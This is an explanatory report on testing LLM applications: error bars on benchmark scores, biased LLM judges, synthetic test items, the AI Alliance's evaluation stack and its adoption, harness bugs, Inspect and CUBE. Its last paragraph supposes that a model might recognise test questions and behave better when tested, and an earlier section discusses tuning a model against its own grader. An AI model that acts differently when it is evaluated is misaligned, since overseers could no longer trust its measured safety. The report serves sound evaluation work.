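Wampler has left open what threshold a result must meet to pass. On a January 2025 slide he asked, "at what threshold do you 'pass'??", and in the 2026 talk he listed "Decide what 'pass' means…" The AI Alliance's *Statistical Tests* suggests accepting results within a measurable confidence window, but leaves the worked examples for later and refers readers to a paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic.

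Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. The score on the sample estimates the score on the larger set. If each answer either passes or fails, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of answers that pass and *n* is the number of independent questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval.

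Suppose the credit union's assistant passes 85 of 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 78 to 92 per cent. If the credit union requires 80 per cent, it can't be confident that the assistant meets the requirement. With 850 passes in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 83 to 87 per cent, and the credit union can be much more confident. Asking ten times as many questions reduces the interval only to about a third of its width.

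That calculation fails if the questions resemble one another. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one. The healthcare prompt could cause the same problem, because its 16 sample messages contain only eight distinct complaints. Four of the complaints appear in three versions, such as "I have trouble breathing" with and without "What should I do?" If 100 generated questions consisted of 25 complaints in four wordings each, and the model treated all four wordings alike, the interval around 85 per cent would run from 71 to 99.

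Scores vary by chance because of which questions are chosen and because the model's answers vary. A developer who reruns the same 100 questions sees only the variation in the answers, so the scores will look steadier than the interval suggests. The US standards institute similarly warns evaluators in its report AI 800-3 against confusing accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general, according to Future Ethics. Asking each question several times helps up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

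Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to steady the scores, though a developer used to deterministic software might prefer it. A true-or-false question that the model got right 60 per cent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it got right 40 per cent of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In his example, this rounding triples the smallest variance the tester can reach. If customers will use the application at temperature zero, that is still the setting to test.

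Choosing between models takes more questions than many teams have. Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A test with 198 questions can reliably detect differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. The credit union's 200 questions would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model that scores 80 per cent is really better than one that scores 75. The software company Basedash had this problem with the assistant that answers its customers' data questions. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes how the company considered a model that cost 70 per cent less than its existing one but scored 55.9 per cent against 63.1. Its engineers then worked out that their benchmark could detect only differences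 of about 10 points or more.

Statistics can't determine what the threshold should be. Oommen (2025), in *Evaluating UCM Internal Chatbot ChatUCM*, used a rule of thumb from survey research to set one for a medical centre's chatbot at 80 per cent, or 70 to 75 per cent for very small samples. That framework measures usability and treats safety separately, but a lower threshold for small samples makes it easiest to pass when the evidence is weakest. A better threshold would depend on the harm from a mistake. The doctor's office could tolerate a few refill requests going to a receptionist, but hardly a 5 per cent failure rate on emergencies. Even a perfect score on 100 emergencies would be inconclusive, because a chatbot that misses 3 per cent of emergencies would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts.

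In *Evals are measurements not tests*, Hughes finds the comparison with unit tests useful but warns that the industry is borrowing too much of the software-testing mindset. The warning applies more to the name "unit benchmark" than to Wampler's argument, since Wampler tells developers to learn some statistics. A team can still get a pass-or-fail result for its test suite by requiring the lower end of the interval, rather than the score, to exceed the threshold.

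### Unreliable judges and artificial questions

A test needs a judge when the chatbot writes its own replies, but not when it only compares labels. The guide also uses a judge to check generated test items. In Wampler's January 2025 version, the test sends the question and the reply to a larger model, which judges whether the reply is good, and the test fails if the model rejects it. The judge's explanation helps the developer find the fault. Wampler argues that teams can afford a larger model here because they call it less often than the one in the product.

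Larger judge models still have biases. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers* (2025) reports that, besides positional bias, model judges prefer wordier answers and struggle to grade mathematics and reasoning. Adding test questions doesn't correct a judge's errors either. Suppose the credit union's assistant gives good replies 85 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts every good reply but also a third of the bad ones. The measured score will be about 90 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the interval will run from 88 to 92 per cent and exclude the true figure, so the larger test will make the credit union more confident in a wrong score.

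The usual remedy is to compare the judge's ratings with human labels, which EvalAssist supports. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* tells developers to have their team label examples first, such as 10 good ones and 20 failures, some obvious and some subtle. The guide's contributors point to EvalAssist and recommend reading the judge's reasons. But their worked example has no comparison with human labels, and a judge with the same misconceptions as the item writer will probably approve items that contain them. A nurse's labels for 50 of the emergency messages would be better evidence than another thousand ratings from gpt-oss:20b.

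A Text2Story (2026) keynote warns against generating artificial questions by asking a chatbot for a batch of correct examples in a single prompt, because the results lack diversity and are "useless for real evaluation". The speaker recommends starting from real logs or existing documents, then varying the difficulty, topic and type of user. The healthcare example generates each file with a single prompt, which is close to what the keynote advises against, although the sample messages give the model some guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), on a Singapore test of a health assistant, also cautions that artificial hostile prompts may not resemble what real users do.

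The Alliance generates test questions partly for practical reasons. Past conversations take a lot of work to convert into test items, privacy law may prevent their use, and people are bad at thinking of unusual cases. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reached a similar compromise in its wider pilot, concluding that nobody has the right test data to hand and that people and AI must both help make it. Wampler's 2026 slide adds "use the real interactions…" to the instruction to generate pairs. Generated questions are a reasonable way to begin, but once a product has users, their messages should gradually replace the generated questions where the law allows.

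The contributors found another fault themselves. Some refill requests were in the emergency file, and some emergencies were in the refill file. Their checking program checks only whether the label fits the question, not whether the item is in the right file. The items may be correct, but the score for the emergency file no longer measures only emergencies. The contributors lean towards sorting the items again by label, which would fix this.

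### Tuning until the test passes

At the end of his January 2025 talk, Wampler wonders whether developers should stop trying to verify a model's behaviour and start "coercing" it. In ordinary test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for a new feature and then writes code until the test passes. In Wampler's version for models, the developer writes a unit benchmark and tunes the model until it passes. An early draft of the AI Alliance's guide raises the question of what would happen if developers abandoned the usual practice of writing and testing software. The AI Alliance's later *From Testing to Tuning* is more cautious, and keeps the benchmarks to show when tuning is necessary and whether it has damaged anything else.

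One candidate method is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems with known correct answers, a grader checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds already, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The Alliance notes that such graders resemble LLM judges and might be used for both testing and tuning. It presents the proposal as speculation and reports no trial.

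Using the same grader for tuning and evaluation would be a mistake. If the grader favours long replies, tuning will make the replies longer and the grader will report an improvement. Training on the benchmark's own questions would deliberately contaminate the test set. The 2024 call for evaluations on the AI Alliance's blog welcomed the way a good target motivates developers, saying that when they get one "we as a community go nuts". That enthusiasm is useful only while the target still represents what users need.

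A developer who stops tuning at the first passing score can be misled by luck, even if she uses new questions each time. Suppose the pass mark is 85 per cent, the assistant's true rate is 80 per cent, and ten rounds of tuning change nothing. If the credit union tests each round on 100 new questions, each round has about a 13 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. The developer would then stop with a model that had not improved. She would probably discover the error if she kept a separate set of questions out of the tuning and used it once at the end.

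## Adoption and limits by late 2026

The AI Alliance surveyed its members at the end of 2024, soon after it published the first documentation for the stack, so the results show what members were doing before the project could have changed much. Spisak, Greco and colleagues (eleven contributors, including Wampler) report 110 responses in the body of their post but 100 in its introduction. Respondents chose one or more answers from lists and could add their own.

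The main uses were chatbots, coding assistants and summarisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama were the most popular, so many members of this coalition for open AI were using closed models. Respondents rated their concern about safety at about 8 out of 10, although two-thirds had never come across a use too risky to deploy. Some members had built their own testing tools and leaderboards, though the Alliance wanted everyone to share common ones. Respondents also named some that weren't on the survey's lists, including the testing tools Citadel Lens, LibrAI and IBM's Granite Guardian, and the Nejumi leaderboard from Weights & Biases.

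Respondents did not trust the existing benchmarks. Their top request was better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) and better guardrails (filters on a model's inputs and outputs). When asked what the survey had left out, they mentioned topics such as autonomous agents and the evaluation of particular use cases.

The survey's sample represents even the Alliance's own membership poorly. About 55 responses, roughly half the total, came from enterprises, but only about 27 of some 140 member organisations (19 per cent) were enterprises. Some companies probably answered more than once, unless other kinds of member called themselves enterprises. Most respondents were in the United States. Developers outside the Alliance may care less about open tools, and the survey was taken too early to measure use of the stack.

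### Promises and delivery

The AI Alliance promised five things in its March 2025 slides. Its website shows how far each had got, though the evidence comes from different months:

| Part | Promise | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Unite the existing taxonomies and show the gaps | Incomplete first draft (September 2025) |
| Evaluators | Gather existing tools and write the missing ones | Link to Unitxt's catalogue and a list of candidates (September 2025) |
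| Leaderboards | Help users find evaluations and compare open models | Some leaderboards available, search still planned (November 2025) |
| Configurations | Let users download a ready-made set-up | Planned (November 2025) |
| Stack | Run evaluators offline and online | Mainly installation pointers (February 2026) |

The AI Alliance calls the taxonomy "very rough and incomplete". Much of the draft sorts existing benchmarks by the ability they test, and some descriptions are wrong. For example, it lists WMDP under reading comprehension, as a test of document processing. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and its questions measure knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. The working group had asked in 2024 for evaluations of weapons risks, but a developer searching the draft for one could easily have missed WMDP.

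The evaluators had progressed less. The AI Alliance's *Evaluators and Benchmarks* directs users to Unitxt "for now" and has "TODO" in place of one candidate's description. The leaderboards include SafetyBAT, which measures how closely the results of different safety benchmarks agree for the same models. This helps developers judge whether one benchmark can replace another. According to the AI Alliance's *Leaderboards*, the planned leaderboards would start with Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite models, and the configurations would come last.

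The AI Alliance's guide to the stack gives three commands for installing EleutherAI's harness, links to Unitxt examples, and briefly introduces the other tools. The Alliance says it is working on easy examples for every component. The credit union's employee could install the parts from this guide, but she would have to work out how to connect them herself.

In December 2025 the introductory file in the AI Alliance's code repository, *The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals*, contained only "skeleton" documentation and a promise that the first code would come soon. The repository had four contributors and no releases. Its page on Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects (*The-AI-Alliance/trust-safety-evals*), listed 12 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub), 2 forks (copies that others can modify) and 38 open issues. By August 2026 the repository had 18 stars and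 3 forks and had last been changed on 29 June, according to Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance repositories*. By comparison, EleutherAI's harness had 9,961 stars and 2,670 forks in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

These counts measure use poorly. A company can install software without starring it, and many people star projects they never run. The harness's 628 open issues may reflect neglect or an active community. The figures also leave out some of the Alliance's code, which it keeps in other repositories. The missing releases are better evidence, because nobody can adopt an unpublished package.

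By June 2026 the Alliance had changed its priorities and was concentrating on developer testing, including unit benchmarks, according to its *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects*. The guide that Wampler started covers this subject. In October the Alliance still listed the guide and the stack among its projects, along with Evaluation Is for Everyone, which is meant to help developers find suitable evaluations. The listing is not evidence that anyone was using these projects.

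### Use of the parts

A general search for the stack and its repository found no outside organisation that reports using the whole stack. Companies seldom publish their internal testing, and the search did not target likely adopters, so it may have missed some users.

The components do have users. According to the survey post, dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use the harness internally. Red Hat pairs the harness with Unitxt, which comes closest to the Alliance's design, but IBM owns Red Hat, so this is weak evidence of independent demand.

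Red Hat's manual also shows why connecting two good tools is not enough. In its demonstration, a small Google model scores 56 per cent accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.36 on WNLI, a language test with two possible answers. F1 combines how many cases of an answer the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer, and macro F1 averages the scores for the two answers.

A model that always gave the same answer would get exactly these figures. If that answer were correct 56.3 per cent of the time, the F1 for that answer would be 2 × 0.563/(1 + 0.563), or 0.72. The F1 for the other answer would be zero, so the average would be 0.36. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice that the model had failed to tell the two answers apart.

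The demonstration also prints "N/A" for the standard errors. The accuracy corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 71, which would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In this case the combined tools gave the user less information than the harness usually does alone.

### What goes wrong in evaluation software

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* that only 22.8 per cent of the 57 harnesses they studied could quantify the uncertainty of a score. Only 8.8 per cent could automatically warn a developer when a score fell between runs, a feature the credit union would want after replacing its model.

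The researchers selected open-source harnesses with at least 500 GitHub stars and recent activity, and collected 19,638 issues that users had posted by 6 January 2026. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the rest. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned running evaluations. The model's labels for root causes matched the researchers' final labels in 89 per cent of cases. The two researchers had initially agreed on only 78 per cent, which suggests that many issues have no single obvious cause.

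The study's figures for environment and dependency problems in set-up (36.2 per cent) and algorithmic errors in scoring (25.9 per cent) are shares of reported issues, not failure rates. GitHub issues include questions and feature requests as well as bug reports, and the study counted them without weighing their severity. Across all stages, missing features, poor documentation and inadequate data checks made up 61.7 per cent of issues, and algorithmic errors 8.3 per cent.

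Scoring errors may still do harm out of proportion to their number, because the software can produce a wrong but plausible score without warning. In one case from EleutherAI's harness, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5 per cent on a trivia test when one program ran the model and 7 per cent when another did. In another case, a bug gave a newer Llama model almost perfect marks for its summaries, and a user discovered the bug only by comparing the marks with published results.

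The findings strengthen the case for the Alliance's unfinished work. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses came with a container image, which packages a program with the other software it needs. A tested container with compatible versions of the harness and Unitxt would remove many of the set-up problems that a credit union is likely to have. With only a list of recommended tools, each user has to solve those problems alone.

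### Inspect and CUBE

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has documented its tools and their use more fully than the Alliance has. It open-sourced its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, in May 2024, five months before the Alliance's first documentation. Inspect standardises how a tester writes, runs and records an evaluation. AISI defines a task as a dataset, a solver (the procedure that gets an answer from the model, perhaps over many steps) and a scorer. The toolkit keeps detailed logs, and a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

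In June 2026 AISI named several outside users of Inspect. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, abandoned its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Other government institutions have also adopted it, and more than 240 people have contributed code. These examples come from Inspect's own developer, but they are specific, and there are no comparable ones for the Alliance's stack.

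AISI then published an Engineering Playbook, which covers the infrastructure around an evaluation, such as isolated machines for running untrusted code and a way to control the cost of model calls. AISI presents it as a "reference architecture", which is close to what the Alliance means by a reference stack. AISI had the advantage of needing these tools for its own evaluations, so it could release software it was already using. But the known users are mostly specialists, so the ordinary business developers the Alliance wants to reach may still lack suitable tools.

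CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) is an AI Alliance project led by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. It standardises how benchmarks for AI agents connect to the platforms that run them. Agents use tools over several steps, so testing them often takes a working environment as well as a set of questions. To test whether an agent can freeze a stolen card, the credit union would need a simulated bank, a way to reset it after each attempt, and a check that the agent had frozen the right card. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) write in *CUBE* that each platform expects these pieces in a different form, and that researchers waste time rewriting the code that connects them.

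CUBE defines the connection at four levels:

- **Task:** how the agent finds and uses its tools, and how the platform resets the environment and obtains a score.
- **Benchmark:** how the platform lists and starts tasks, which may share one simulated bank.
- **Package:** how to install the benchmark, and which computing resources it needs.
- **Registry:** a public catalogue with each benchmark's licences, hardware requirements and compliance checks.

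A benchmark developer writes this interface once, and any platform that supports CUBE can run the benchmark. Every package must also include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. If the script does not get full marks, something is wrong with the benchmark, and the developer finds out without paying for any model calls. This check guards directly against some of the silent scoring errors that Zhao and colleagues describe.

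At its launch, CUBE covered nine benchmarks according to the paper, or ten according to the AI Alliance's *CUBE*, out of more than 300 published for agents. AgentBeats, a rival platform from Berkeley, already covered more than 250 benchmarks of various kinds. Lacoste and colleagues acknowledge that platforms will wait for benchmarks before they support the standard, while benchmark authors will wait for platforms. They planned to recruit early supporters on both sides and reach critical mass by the end of 2026. In June the software was still in alpha, an early test stage, according to the AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard*.

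CUBE and the reference stack overlap only partly. The stack recommends tools for running evaluations, mostly with fixed questions, while CUBE specifies an interface that competing tools can share. Several IBM researchers helped write the CUBE paper, including Elron Bandel, who also worked on Unitxt. The Alliance lists CUBE with its agent projects, separately from the stack. A developer who wants to test both a model and an agent has to choose between CUBE and the stack or learn both.

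### What shared tests cannot establish

Even if every developer used the same evaluation software, they would still need to agree on which results make a model safe enough to release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, and notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The report, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, dates from July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026.

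Company policies do not reliably fill this gap. Meta, one of the Alliance's founders, released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published that July, encourages safety measures before release, partly because developers have little ability to monitor an open model afterwards. A shared harness could make test results easier to compare, but a developer could still ignore those results when deciding whether to release a model.

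Wampler's advice to test a model again after tuning may not be enough either. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through further training, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. Retesting also doesn't stop people who remove safeguards on purpose, since they have no reason to run the tests or publish the results. The original developer cannot recall the weights or test every version others might make.

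Another problem is that a capable model might be able to tell the credit union's 200 questions from members' messages, because the questions are neatly written and mention no real accounts. If the model behaved better during the test as a result, more questions of the same kind would not correct the score. Checking replies to real members would help, but Zhao and colleagues found that only 4 of the 57 harnesses could sample live traffic. Such checks also start only after members have begun relying on the assistant.
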